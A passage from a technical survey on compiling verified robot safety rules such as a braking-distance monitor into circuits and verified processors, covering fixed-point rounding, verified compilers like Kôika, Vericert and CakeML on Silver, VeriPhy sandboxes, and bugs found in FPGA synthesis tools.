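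The guarantee is more useful for a goal such as "do not crash". If the condition holds now, the action has to ensure that it still holds at the next tick, which is the main step of a proof by induction. But the programmer writes the reduction rules, and the compiler treats them as true. Given a false rule, such as one that says any speed below 1 metre per second avoids a crash, the compiler produces a circuit that follows it. The programmer also has to choose a condition that the robot can maintain. As the proof in dL showed, this condition has to include room to brake, not only that the robot has not crashed.

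#### Limits, and whether the circuits became hardware

A circuit can compute any function of a fixed number of bits in constant time, but it may need exponentially many gates. Rosenschein calls the constant time "merely academic" in such cases. If programmers could describe the world in unrestricted logic, no compiler could always find the right circuit, so Ruler accepts only restricted rules similar to those in the language Prolog. Programmers can still write descriptions that take far too long to compile. If they stop the compiler early, they get a circuit that is correct but carries less information.

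Rosenschein tested Ruler on several small examples that involved tracking objects. The group also studied computer vision, but did not find a general way to compile a description of objects into a circuit that recognises them.

The circuits seem to have run as software. The abstract of *Rex* (Kaelbling, 1987) mentions custom chips only as a possible use of the language. By 1988, Rex was controlling a mobile robot at SRI, the research institute where the work began, and updating its state many times a second. The 1990 report describes new parts of the Rex compiler that produce Lisp and C for robot experiments, and a planned demonstration in which a Rex program on one computer sends commands over a network to a robot arm. A Rex program run as software still does a bounded amount of work per update, but it shares a processor with other software and needs an operating system.

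### From Copilot to an FPGA

Copilot now provides a way to compile a robot DSL to hardware. Its original compiler produces C, and a newer one produces Bluespec, an HDL that an existing compiler translates into Verilog. The FPGA manufacturer's tools then turn the Verilog into a configuration for the chip.

Scott chose Bluespec over Verilog and VHDL, the two most common HDLs, partly because its programs have a structure similar to Copilot's. A Copilot stream has one value per tick, and a Bluespec register keeps its value until the circuit changes it at a clock tick. A stream that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on looks like this in Copilot:

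```
countUp = [1] ++ (countUp + 1)
```

In Bluespec it becomes a register that starts at 1, with an instruction to update it at every tick:

```
countUp <- mkReg 1
countUp := countUp + 1
```

A stream of sensor readings becomes a register that another part of the hardware fills. A trigger becomes a Bluespec rule, which consists of a condition and an action. If the streams `need` and `distance` already exist, the main part of the stopping rule is one line in each language:

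```
trigger "brake" (need >= distance) []          -- Copilot
"brake": when (need >= distance) ==> brake     -- Bluespec
```

Bluespec also prevents some mistakes that are easy to make in Verilog. Suppose a multiplier takes three clock ticks to compute `need`. In Verilog, nothing stops an engineer from comparing `need` with the distance after two ticks, when the wires still carry a meaningless value. In *Defining Safe Hardware Design*, Nigam calls a language "latency-safe" if it prevents this mistake, and "resource-safe" if it also stops one component from sending another an input it is not ready for. Nigam writes that Bluespec is arguably the first HDL with both properties.

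The Bluespec compiler achieves this partly by adding a scheduler, a circuit that detects when two rules need the same resource in the same cycle and stops one of them from running. The scheduler takes up chip area, although experts can remove much of its circuitry. Scheduling also matters for safety. Suppose one rule sends the motor a brake command and another sends a turn command, but the motor accepts only one command per cycle. The scheduler has to drop or delay one of them, and the engineer has to make sure it is never the brake command.

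#### How well the translation is supported

When Scott gave the talk, the tool could translate every example in Copilot's test suite, and a large set of tests compared the Bluespec's behaviour with the original Copilot's. The tool supported addition, multiplication, square roots and other basic operations on floating-point numbers, but not sines, cosines, powers or logarithms. A rule for a robot that drives in curves would probably have to avoid trigonometry or take the values from a table.

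The tool is still under development. Dedden, Goodloe and colleagues (2026) released version 4.6.1 of *copilot-bluespec* on 8 January 2026. According to its description, the generated code uses constant memory and time. The package had 407 downloads in total, so few people outside the project can have tried it. The tests that run the Bluespec compiler are off by default.

Nobody has proved that the Bluespec matches the Copilot program. CopilotVerifier checks only C. When its developers ran it on Copilot's own test programs, it found faults in the Copilot-to-C compiler that years of use had not revealed, which is a reason to want a similar tool for hardware.

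A similar verifier for circuits might have less to prove. Most of the proof tasks for the thermostat monitor concerned the array that holds its readings. A circuit could keep the five readings in five registers and shift them by one register at every tick, so there would be no array index to check.

### Routes from robot models and timing rules

RoboChart and RoboSim get their meaning from a form of CSP, so a translation from CSP to circuits could be a step towards compiling them to hardware. Kuipers and colleagues built one for a small part of CSP. Their tool turns a graphical CSP model into Clash, a hardware language based on Haskell, and the Clash compiler produces VHDL.

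Each process in the model becomes a block that starts when it receives a token, a signal on a wire. To run two processes in sequence, the circuit passes the token to the first and then to the second. To run them in parallel, it sends a token to both and waits until both have returned theirs. When one process sends a value to another, the sender keeps its token until the receiver confirms that the value has arrived.

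The circuits are small. A process that sends an 8-bit number to another uses 23 logic elements, the basic blocks of an FPGA, and a version with two senders and two receivers uses 37. Kuipers and colleagues also built a faulty version in which the senders and receivers use their two channels in opposite orders, so each side waits forever for the other. Its circuit got stuck too, as it should if the translation preserves the program's behaviour.

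The translation was checked by simulation. It has no operator for choosing between events, so it cannot express a robot that drives until an obstacle appears or a timer runs out. Most RoboChart models need such choices, as well as the timing that RoboChart's version of CSP adds.

In *Applying High-Level Synthesis for Synthesizing Hardware Runtime STL Monitors of Mission-Critical Properties*, Selyunin, Nguyen and colleagues start from signal temporal logic (STL), which can express time limits and compare measurements with thresholds. They write each operator in C++ and use high-level synthesis to turn the code into a circuit. They test whether the circuit gives the same results as the C++. To save circuit area, they reduce true-or-false values to one bit and use fewer bits for integers.

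Selyunin and colleagues use the example of a missile launched from a ship. After the launch signal, the firing signal must follow within four time steps, and no detonation may occur for five steps after that. A circuit cannot read future signals, so they rewrite the rule to refer only to the past. The monitor then gives its verdict nine steps after the launch signal, because the rule can depend on signals up to that step.

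Such a delay is acceptable for finding faults in a test, but a robot's monitor has to act before the collision. The stopping rule avoids the delay because it depends only on the current speed and distance and one bit of memory. The safety proof already covers the robot's future motion, since it includes a calculation of how far the robot could travel.

### Hardware compilers with proofs

The tools described so far rely on tests to show that the circuit matches its source. Three research compilers instead have machine-checked proofs, each covering a different part of the translation.

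*The Essence of Bluespec* (Bourgeat, Pit-Claudel and colleagues, 2020) presents Kôika, a simplified relative of Bluespec. In Bluespec, the compiler largely decides which rules run together in a cycle, and its decisions can be hard to predict. In Kôika, the programmer writes the schedule, and the semantics determines exactly what happens in each cycle.

The team proved in Coq that the rules that run in a cycle have the same effect as if they had run one after another. An engineer can therefore check that each rule preserves an invariant without considering every combination of rules. The team also proved that the compiled circuit computes the register values that the semantics prescribes, but this proof ends before the step that prints the circuit as Verilog. Kôika adds gates that detect conflicts between rules while the circuit runs, though the team argues that analysis during compilation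 could remove most of these gates.

Lutsig, by Andreas Lööw (2021), handles the next step, compiling a subset of Verilog into a netlist for certain FPGAs. Because of a proof in the proof assistant HOL4, what an engineer proves about the Verilog also holds for the netlist. The proof covers what the circuit computes in each clock cycle, but not how fast the clock can run before signals arrive too late.

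Using Kôika and Lutsig together would not yet give a single proof covering both. They use different proof assistants, and someone would have to verify Kôika's Verilog printer against Lutsig's Verilog semantics.

*Formal Verification of High-Level Synthesis* (Herklotz, Pollard and colleagues, 2021) presents Vericert, which extends CompCert to compile C to Verilog instead of machine code. Its theorem has the same form as CompCert's: if the C program does not go wrong, the Verilog has the same behaviour. On a standard set of numerical programs, Vericert's circuits were about the same size as those of an unverified optimising tool, but roughly ten times slower. Most of the difference came from division, without which they were only about twice as slow.

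The speed hardly matters for the stopping rule, which has a tenth of a second to produce an answer. The rule also needs no division in hardware, because the braking rate is constant and the engineer can divide by it in advance. Vericert's restriction to whole numbers is more of an obstacle, because someone must rewrite the arithmetic of any monitor that uses floating-point numbers before Vericert can compile it.

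Kôika looks like the most promising target for Copilot. Copilot's streams and triggers already translate into registers and rules, which Kôika also has. Proving that translation correct would extend the guarantee from the monitor to the circuit, and Lutsig shows that the next step can be proved correct too.

### The stopping rule in fixed-point arithmetic

A designer can avoid floating point by using fixed-point numbers, which are whole-number multiples of a small unit. With ten fractional bits, the unit is 1/1024, so a distance of 1 metre becomes 1,024 units of slightly less than a millimetre each.

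For the robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared, accelerates at up to 1 and decides every 0.1 seconds, the stopping rule allows acceleration only if

d > 0.25v² + 0.15v + 0.0075

The number 0.25 is exactly 256 units, but 0.15 is 153.6 units and 0.0075 is 7.68, which we round up to 154 and 8. At 1 metre per second, the robot must then keep a distance of 256 + 154 + 8 = 418 units, or about 0.4082 metres, which is 0.7 millimetres more than the exact 0.4075 metres.

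Rounding the constants down gives 256 + 153 + 7 = 416 units, or 0.40625 metres. Suppose the obstacle is 417 units (about 0.4072 metres) away. The circuit lets the robot accelerate for another tenth of a second, after which it is moving at 1.1 metres per second and has 0.3022 metres left, but needs 0.3025 metres to stop. Even at full braking, it hits the obstacle at about 3 centimetres per second.

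This circuit violates the theorem's guarantee that the robot is at rest whenever it touches an obstacle, although nobody would be hurt at that speed. If a circuit may err even slightly in the dangerous direction, somebody has to work out how large the error can be for every speed and distance. Rounding towards stopping avoids that work, and here it makes the robot stop less than a millimetre earlier than necessary.

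Rounding to the nearest unit is not always safe. With ten fractional bits, it happens to give the safe values, 154 and 8. With eight, 0.15 is 38.4 units, which rounds to 38. A robot moving at 1.023 metres per second could then accelerate with an obstacle 0.4219 metres away, although it needs 0.4229 metres to do so safely. An engineer who went from ten fractional bits to eight to save circuit area would therefore make a safe circuit unsafe without changing the formula.

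"Always round up" is also wrong, because some quantities have to go down.

| Quantity | Safe direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed v | Up | A faster robot needs more room |
| Distance d to the obstacle | Down | The robot must not rely on room it does not have |
| Constants 0.25, 0.15 and 0.0075 | Up | They increase the required distance |
| Braking rate b, if the chip stores it separately | Down | Weaker brakes need more room |
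| Results of multiplications in the formula | Up | They are part of the required distance |

The last row is easy to overlook. Squaring a number with ten fractional bits gives one with twenty, and the usual way to return to ten is to drop the last ten bits, which rounds down. The designer can avoid this by not shortening the result at all. Let V be the speed and D the distance, both in units of 1/1024. The rule with its rounded constants is

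D > V²/4096 + 154V/1024 + 8

Multiplying both sides by 4,096 removes the fractions:

4096·D > V² + 616·V + 32768

Multiplying D by 4,096 needs no gates, because it only shifts the bits by twelve places. Since 616 = 512 + 64 + 32 + 8, multiplying V by it takes three additions of shifted copies. Squaring V is the only full multiplication. If the robot stays below 2 metres per second and the distance below 16 metres, V fits in 11 bits and D in 14, and the main part of the rule in Verilog is

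```
wire [22:0] need  = V*V + 616*V + 32768;
wire [25:0] room  = {D, 12'b0};
wire        brake = (need >= room) || (last && V != 0);
always @(posedge clock) last <= brake;
```

The notation `[22:0]` gives `need` 23 bits, and `{D, 12'b0}` is D followed by twelve zeros. The register `last` holds the value of `brake` from the previous clock tick, so it corresponds to `pre brake` in the Lustre program.

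#### One bit too few

Rounding errors are small, but losing a number's high bits can cause very large errors. If the designer declares `need` as `[21:0]`, giving it only 22 bits, Verilog discards the top bit without stopping the compilation. Nigam describes such width mismatches as a common source of bugs in older HDLs, and newer languages reject them.

If `need` has only 22 bits, it wraps around to zero when the required distance reaches 1 metre. At about 1.715 metres per second the robot needs 1.001 metres, but the circuit computes less than 1 millimetre, so it lets the robot accelerate when it is almost touching the obstacle. Tests at 1 metre per second would not reveal the fault, because the missing bit is zero at that speed.

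Inputs too large for the circuit to store need similar care. If the scanner reports 20 metres, the circuit can use the largest distance it can store, because this underestimates the distance, which is safe. Doing the same for a speed above 2 metres per second would be unsafe, because it would underestimate the speed. The circuit should brake instead, or the motor should be unable to go that fast.

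#### Proving that the rounding is safe

The whole argument fits in one line. Suppose the input registers satisfy V ≥ 1024v and D ≤ 1024d, where v and d are the true speed and distance, and write f(v) for the exact required distance. If the circuit does not command braking, then

1024·d ≥ D > (V² + 616·V + 32768)/4096 ≥ 1024·f(V/1024) ≥ 1024·f(v)

The first step holds because D was rounded down, and the second is the test in the circuit. The third holds because the constants were rounded up. The fourth holds because V was rounded up and a faster robot never needs less room. Therefore d > f(v), so the circuit permits acceleration only when the exact rule does.

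The two conditions on V and D connect the numbers in the circuit with the physical quantities in the rule. They supply the relation between source and target traces that Abate and colleagues' version of compiler correctness requires. The circuit permits less than the rule, which is acceptable for a safety property. At 1 metre per second, rounding adds at most about 2.3 millimetres in total to the distance the robot keeps, much less than the errors in the MARVeLus trials.

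A proof assistant or a solver can check these inequalities easily, but someone has to state them. A verified compiler such as Vericert preserves the source program's arithmetic, so if the programmer rounds in the wrong direction, the circuit does too.

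## Proofs that cover several layers at once

A robot's rules can also run as software. A verified compiler translates them into machine code for a processor whose design has its own correctness proof. This still requires a hardware proof, but one processor can run many different rules. Researchers have built several such systems and combined the proofs about their layers into larger theorems.

### VeriPhy, from motion to machine code

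The dL proof of the stopping rule covers a robot's motion but not its software. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, describe a pipeline that carries such a proof down to machine code. They tried it on a small ground robot with a simpler rule than the one derived earlier, because their model lets the robot change speed instantly. If V is the maximum speed, d the distance to the obstacle and ε the longest time between decisions, the rule is

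if d ≥ εV, drive at any speed from 0 to V; otherwise stop

The robot covers at most εV before its next decision, so d never falls below zero.

The engineer supplies the proved model and a controller, which needs no proof and can use any programming language. VeriPhy then generates a sandbox, a program that runs the controller and tests each speed v⁺ that it proposes:

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0

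KeYmaera X derives a test from the model and proves that the model allows every speed that passes. If a speed fails the test, the sandbox stops the robot.

The sandbox also tests the assumptions about the world. After the robot has driven at speed v for a time t, the sandbox reads the new distance d⁺ and checks that

t ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t)

The second condition requires the robot to have enough room for the rest of the interval. The test robot had a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and an ε of 0.22 seconds, so it needed at least 5.5 centimetres of room to keep driving. Suppose it sets off at full speed 6 centimetres from an obstacle and reads its sensors after 0.2 seconds. It should then be 1 centimetre from the obstacle, and the condition requires at least 0.5 centimetres. If the obstacle has moved 0.8 centimetres closer, the check fails and the sandbox raises an alarm. An obstacle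 that jumps from 75 centimetres away to 40 causes no alarm, because the robot still has enough room. After an alarm, control passes to recovery code that the proof does not cover.

VeriPhy also does much of the arithmetic reasoning that the designer of the fixed-point circuit had to do by hand. It represents each quantity by lower and upper bounds, both 32-bit integers, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. The sandbox treats "unknown" as a failed test and stops the robot. A number too large for 32 bits becomes infinity instead of wrapping round to a small value, so an overflow in the required distance also stops the robot. The team measured time in milliseconds and speed in millimetres per second, so every product of the two is a whole number of micrometres.

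The sandbox is written in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler. The final theorem is that the robot is in a safe state if it started in one, the sensors and motors behave as specified, the program has not run out of memory, and the sandbox has not reported a departure from the model.

#### What the proof took and what it leaves out

The user has to prove only that the model is safe, and the pipeline does everything else. For the example robot, the safety proof of the sandbox has about 200,000 steps. Bohrer and colleagues wrote a separate checker for such proofs and verified it in Isabelle, adding about 7,000 lines to an existing 15,000. The checker confirms the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

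The chain uses three provers: KeYmaera X for the motion, Isabelle for the arithmetic and HOL4 for the compiler. People translated some definitions from Isabelle to HOL4 by hand, and no single program checks the whole chain. Users also have to trust a small parser and the solver for real arithmetic. They have to keep the unverified controller out of the sandbox's memory, because a controller that can overwrite the sandbox's test can drive at any speed.

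The theorem also assumes exact sensor readings and instant stopping, but the robot's laser could be off by 3 centimetres and the robot needed about 2.5 centimetres to stop. To compensate, the team subtracted a margin from the measured distance. The margin matters because the safety property is only d ≥ 0, so a robot in the model can reach the obstacle at full speed at the end of an interval and still count as safe. The earlier dL theorem instead requires the robot to be at rest when it touches anything.

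In one test, the team gave the robot a faulty controller that jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The sandbox took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. VeriPhy has also generated sandboxes for a train controller and for a robot that controls its acceleration, as the stopping rule does, but the team reported no hardware trials of these. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work rebuilt the method on a different mathematical foundation to make it more robust and cover more kinds of model.

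### CakeML on the Silver processor

VeriPhy's machine code runs on ordinary ARM and x64 processors, and its theorem assumes that they work as documented. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Lööw, Kumar and colleagues removed this assumption for CakeML programs by building a processor called Silver and proving its design correct. Silver is a simple 32-bit processor that runs instructions one at a time, in order. The team ran it on an FPGA.

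Their main example is a program that counts words. The top layer is a mathematical definition of the right answer, and the layer below is a CakeML program with a proof that it computes this answer. The compiler's theorem extends the result to machine code. The machine code relies on input and output routines that an operating system would normally provide, so the team wrote these for Silver and verified them by hand. The next layer is the instruction set, which defines what each instruction does. The lowest layer is a Verilog description of the processor, with a proof that executing any number of instructions corresponds to running the circuit for some number of clock cycles.

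All this combines into one theorem in HOL4. If the memory holds the program and an input of up to about 5 megabytes, and the memory and other outside hardware behave as modelled, the Verilog circuit eventually halts. It outputs the correct word count, or only the beginning of that answer if the program runs out of memory.

The method also works for much larger programs, including the CakeML compiler. But Silver is slow. It takes a few seconds to sort a 1,000-line file, and about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds.

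The theorem covers nothing below the Verilog. Lööw and colleagues still trust the code that prints the Verilog, the commercial tool that turns it into an FPGA configuration, the FPGA and the memory chip. They also trust a Python script that runs on a neighbouring ARM processor, loads the memory and displays the output. They chose this arrangement for convenience and say that simpler hardware could replace it. Lutsig, the verified Verilog compiler that Lööw built later, could in principle replace part of the commercial tool.

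Silver's programs have all their input in memory when they start, but a robot's controller has to keep reading new distances while the robot moves.

Efforts to verify a whole computer go back to the late 1980s, when the CLI stack combined a verified processor with two verified compilers. One of its architects, J Strother Moore, called the compilers' languages "too simple to be of practical use", partly because they had no input or output.

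### A lightbulb and a garage door

The MIT lightbulb controller takes commands from a network through an Ethernet card and switches a lamp on and off. Erbsen and colleagues describe the application, device drivers, compiler and processor as one mathematical object in Coq. They prove functional correctness, meaning that the system produces only outputs that its specification allows for the inputs it receives. The processor uses RISC-V, a standard instruction set that many manufacturers support, whereas earlier projects invented simpler ones.

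According to a project description from SIGPLAN, a society for programming-language researchers, the team first built the controller from a commercial RISC-V microcontroller and C code compiled with GCC. They then replaced the hardware and the software separately with versions written in Coq, and showed that each new half worked with the original version of the other. This is a useful test because two halves designed by the same team can share a mistake about the interface between them. A robotics team could do the same with a robot that already drives.

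The proof covers the digital parts of the system. It does not cover the Ethernet card, the lamp, or the step from the processor's description to a physical chip. The final version runs on an FPGA, but the team designed it so that a factory could later make it as a custom chip.

The successor controls a Lego garage door that only the holder of a secret cryptographic key can open or close over the internet. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) prove that the installed software handles network packets according to a mathematical specification of the cryptography and stays within a fixed amount of memory. Machine code is the only programming language in the theorem's statement, and the only verification tool that has to be correct is Coq's core proof checker.

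This project omits the processor proof and uses an ordinary microcontroller, but its proofs cover much more complicated software. The team used different languages and proof methods for different parts, and their productivity varied widely between methods. A robot would probably need a similar mixture, since a formula for braking distance and a driver for a laser scanner require very different proofs.

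### Why the middle specifications drop out

Each layer of these systems has a specification that the layers above and below it share. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Chlipala points out that the specifications in the middle can be the longest. The definition of a popular programming language can fill a book, while the requirement for a small but important program may fit on one page. If people had to check every definition by eye, each extra layer would add risk.

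A joined proof avoids this, because the earlier argument about traces extends to any number of layers. Let L(R) be the set of traces that the programming language's definition allows for the rules R. Let M(c) be the traces that the instruction set allows for the compiled code c, and H(c) the traces that the processor's circuit can produce when it runs c. S is again the set of safe traces. To keep the formulas short, suppose that the assumptions about the world hold. The proofs about the rules, the compiler and the processor are then

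L(R) ⊆ S

M(c) ⊆ L(R)

H(c) ⊆ M(c)

Together they give

H(c) ⊆ S

L and M no longer appear in the conclusion, so understanding the theorem requires reading only S and the definition of the hardware language behind H.

The stopping rule, which brakes if `need > d`, shows what happens when a middle definition is wrong. Suppose the language definition mistakenly gives `>` the meaning of `<`. If the compiler produces code for the ordinary `>`, the compiler's proof fails because the code does not match the definition. If the compiler follows the definition, the safety proof of the rules fails because the robot would start braking only when it had more than enough distance to stop.

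If the definition gives `>` the meaning of `≥` and the compiler follows it, all three proofs succeed. The definition is wrong, but the only effect is that the robot also brakes when the distance equals the required distance, which is safe.

Joining proofs has exposed mistakes. The theorem about the CakeML compiler assumes that the program has been loaded correctly. When Lööw and colleagues tried to prove this for Silver, they found that the assumption contained contradictory requirements about where data is placed in memory. No machine could meet them, so strictly speaking the theorem had guaranteed nothing about any compiled program. The mistake was easy to fix, but nobody had noticed it before they tried to prove the assumption.

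The argument works only if one proof system checks everything. VeriPhy defines its language in both Isabelle and HOL4, and neither prover would detect a difference between the two definitions. People therefore still have to compare the definitions, even though these are in the middle of the chain.

#### The bottom specification can be wrong too

If the chain of proofs ends at the instruction set, the definition of the instruction set has to be right. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small teaching operating-system kernel, against the official mathematical model of RISC-V. They found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the model. If the model's bug had gone unnoticed, a proof could have relied on behaviour that real processors don't have. If a processor were also proved correct against the model, the model would become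 a specification in the middle of the chain, and consequential mistakes in it would tend to show up as failed proofs.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich also did without a verified compiler. They compiled the kernel with GCC and proved their theorem about the resulting 8,725 instructions, so a mistake in GCC either breaks the proof or doesn't affect what they proved. This also protects against sabotage. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, another of Chlipala's posts, recounts Ken Thompson's 1984 warning about a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to certain programs and copies this behaviour into every new version of itself, so that the source code of both the program and the compiler can show no sign of the backdoor. A proof about the machine code would fail if the backdoor broke the specification.

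The drawback is that a proof about machine code can need repair whenever the program changes. AI agents did most of the tedious work of writing this proof, which is in Rocq (formerly Coq) and has about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel's source code. The project took 102 days, including developing the method. People designed the overall plan and the main intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

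### Mistakes that a joined proof does not catch

Chlipala cautions, however, that middle specifications may still have serious flaws in aspects the main theorem does not cover. For robots, the most important of these aspects is timing.

The theorem about Silver guarantees that the circuit "eventually" reaches the right result but does not limit the number of clock cycles, so a braking command that arrived after an hour would satisfy it. The main theorem about xv6 is weaker still in this respect. It restricts which outputs may appear but does not require any, so a kernel that hung before passing on the braking command would not violate it.

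VeriPhy checks timing while the robot runs instead of proving a limit in advance. Suppose the robot is 6 centimetres from an obstacle, the sandbox lets it drive at 25 centimetres per second, and the sensor software then hangs for half a second. The robot hits the obstacle after 0.24 seconds, about a quarter of a second before the sensor software responds and the sandbox can detect the delay. Bohrer and colleagues reduce the risk by clearing unused memory at the end of every cycle, so that this work does not interrupt the program at unpredictable moments. A hardware timer that applies the brakes when no command arrives in time would help more, because it would not depend on the delayed program.

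A theorem about time would need a numerical bound, for example that the braking command leaves the processor within 50,000 clock cycles of a sensor reading. The engineer could convert this bound into seconds and include it in ε. Proving it requires limits on the memory's response time and the program's running time, which the theorem about Silver does not provide.

A verified system can also leak information. Chlipala gives the example of an email server whose specification lets it list messages in any order. The server could choose an order that depends on another user's mail, and so reveal something about that mail without breaking the specification. Even if the specification fixes the order, the time the server takes to answer can reveal the same information.

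The stopping rule leaves a similar choice open, since it allows any speed that leaves room to brake. A home robot with a compromised controller could move safely at all times and still encode what its camera sees in small changes of speed, which anybody watching through a window could read. Chlipala suggests that a specification should offer a set of acceptable functions and make the system commit to one of them. For the robot, each function could set the speed from the distance alone, so that the speed could not carry a message from the camera. This would also rule out much useful behaviour, such as slowing down when the camera sees a child.

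Proofs about leaks are harder for fast processors, which reorder instructions and start some before it is certain that they are needed. *Towards Verifying Correctness and Timing Properties for Out-of-Order Machines* (Nwabueze, 2026) proves results about individual parts of such a processor, including that the time a multiplier takes does not reveal secret data. The design delays every memory access that might turn out to be unnecessary, which loses much of the speed but makes the proof easier. A complete proof for the processor is still future work. Proving that a processor's timing leaks no secrets also does not show that it meets its deadlines, which is what a braking robot needs.

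### A verified processor or a dedicated circuit

For a robot, the choice depends mainly on how many rules there are and how often they change.

| | Verified processor | Dedicated circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Depends on the program and the memory | The same number of clock cycles every time |
| Changing a rule | Load a new program | Reload the FPGA or make a new chip |
| Proof for a single rule | Rule, compiler, input and output routines, and processor | Rule, rounding and translation to a circuit |
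| Proof for each further rule | Only the new rule | The new rule and its rounding, if a verified tool does the translation |
| Separation from other software | Needs its own processor or proved memory protection | Comes from the separate hardware |

Processor speed matters less for robot control than for compiling, which took Silver four hours. Silver compiled roughly 5,000 to 7,000 times more slowly than the Intel processor. If the same ratio held for the stopping rule, a calculation that takes a microsecond on the Intel processor would take 5 to 7 milliseconds on Silver, which is short compared with a decision interval of a tenth of a second. In VeriPhy's trials, each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, most of it spent in the Python software for the distance sensor, so a faster processor design would have made little difference.

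The processor has the advantage of a reusable proof. An engineer who lowers the braking rate in the rule doesn't have to change the theorems about the compiler and the processor. As with an FPGA, the robot needs access controls on loading a new version.

For one short rule that rarely changes, the circuit still looks better, partly because its proof is smaller. The safety argument for the fixed-point stopping rule took one line of inequalities, while Lööw and colleagues found that connecting compiled programs to Silver took significantly more work than they expected. For a robot with dozens of rules about speeds, zones and tasks, the work of proving the processor correct is spread over all of them. An engineer could also put the stopping rule in a circuit next to the brakes and run the other rules on a verified processor.

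### Links that remain separate

The main projects cover different stretches of the chain.

| Project | Physical motion | Installed machine code | Processor design |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriPhy | Yes | Yes | No |
| CakeML on Silver | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lightbulb | No | Yes | Yes |
| Garage door | No | Yes | No |
| xv6 | No | Yes | No |

None of them connects a proof about a robot's motion to one about the processor that controls it, and none extends the proof from the processor's description to its gates. They also don't start from a robot DSL such as RoboChart, so an engineer using one would first have to relate its semantics to dL or CakeML.

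Other recent work covers parts of the chain. Bergeron and Gorna (2026), in *From Rocq to Metal*, run program logic verified in Rocq on Cortex-M microcontrollers, which are too small for the software such programs usually need. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) concerns the boundary between compiler proofs and hardware proofs. Whalen and Williams aim to verify every layer of small networked devices, from the gates to the application, including devices that act on the physical world. This is the closest goal to a verified robot, and they are starting with network software.

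The shortest way to a joined proof for a robot may be to run VeriPhy's sandbox on Silver, because both already use CakeML and HOL4. Somebody would have to replace Silver's preloaded input with verified routines that read a distance sensor and command the motors, prove a limit on the length of each control cycle, and move the definitions and proofs about motion from Isabelle into HOL4. They would then have to replace the rule that VeriPhy tested with one that includes braking distance. VeriPhy's model of a robot that controls its acceleration is a starting point for that rule.

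## From circuit description to working chip

The proofs about Silver and the lightbulb controller end at a circuit description. Before the circuit can control a robot's brakes, several more programs must process that description and a factory must make the chip. Engineers rarely have proofs about these programs, so they test the programs or check each design that comes out of them.

### The steps below the HDL

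An FPGA contains thousands of small lookup tables, each of which can act as any gate with a few inputs. Synthesis turns the Verilog into a netlist of these tables and registers. Placement assigns each one to a spot on the chip, and routing picks the wires between them. After timing analysis, another program writes the bitstream, the file that configures the FPGA. For a custom chip, the tools instead produce a layout, which goes to a factory.

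| Step | What can go wrong | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | The netlist computes something different from the Verilog | Equivalence checking, or simulation of the netlist |
| Placement and routing | A late optimisation changes the logic, or two signals share a wire | Simulation with the delays of the finished layout |
| Timing analysis | The assumed delays or clock speed are wrong | Tests on the chip when it is hot or short of voltage |
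| Bitstream | The file configures a different circuit | Tests on the configured chip |
| Manufacture | The chip has a defect, or somebody has altered it | Factory tests and inspection |

### Bugs in synthesis tools

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, Herklotz and Wickerson (2020) gave random Verilog designs to five tools to see how far engineers can trust synthesis. An equivalence checker then searched for inputs that make each netlist's outputs differ from those of its design. The tests took 18,000 hours of processor time.

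| Tool | Designs tested | Wrong netlists |
|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 7,164 (27.1%) |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 611 (2.3%) |
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 1,134 (2.4%) |
| XST 14.7 | 47,992 | 539 (1.1%) |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0 |
| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1 | 43 | 17 (39.5%) |

One of the Yosys bugs affected this line, in which `w` has three bits:

```
assign y = 1'b1 >> (w * 3'b110);
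```

The line shifts a 1 to the right by 6w places. If w is 4, the product is 24, but Verilog keeps only its lowest three bits here. Those are all zero, so the 1 should stay where it is. Yosys kept the whole product, shifted the 1 by 24 places and got 0.

An engineer can't use these percentages to estimate how likely a real design is to fail, because people don't write designs like the random ones and a single bug can make thousands of tests fail. All 17 failures in Quartus Prime Lite came from one function, `$signed`, and none of 137 further designs without it failed. Newer versions of a tool can also fail more often. Of 703 designs that Herklotz and Wickerson ran through four versions of Vivado, 22 failed in the 2016 versions and 43 in 2018.2.

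Later studies found more bugs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, added or removed code that should not affect a design's output and checked whether the output changed. In five months they reported 15 bugs in newer versions of Yosys, Vivado and Quartus, 11 of which produced wrong circuits. Vendors already knew about four of the 15. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) reports 18 bugs found in three months of 2024, including some in simulators. Many bugs, like several Vivado bugs in *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025), only crash the tool, which wastes time but does not put a faulty circuit on a robot.

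#### High-level synthesis

Engineers who write a monitor in C or C++, as Selyunin and colleagues do, need another tool to turn the program into Verilog. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of High-Level Synthesis Tools*, Herklotz, Du and colleagues (2021) gave 6,700 random C programs to four such tools and compared the resulting hardware with the output of GCC. At least one tool crashed or produced wrong hardware for 1,191 of the programs.

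Bambu failed on 918 programs, LegUp on 167, Vivado HLS on 83 and Intel's compiler on 26. A development version of Bambu that fixed one reported bug failed on only 17. Herklotz and colleagues traced the failures they examined to at least eight bugs. In one, Vivado HLS shifted a number right by one place twice and lost a high bit, making the result about 67 million too small. The same kind of mistake in the stopping rule's `need` would let the robot accelerate towards a wall.

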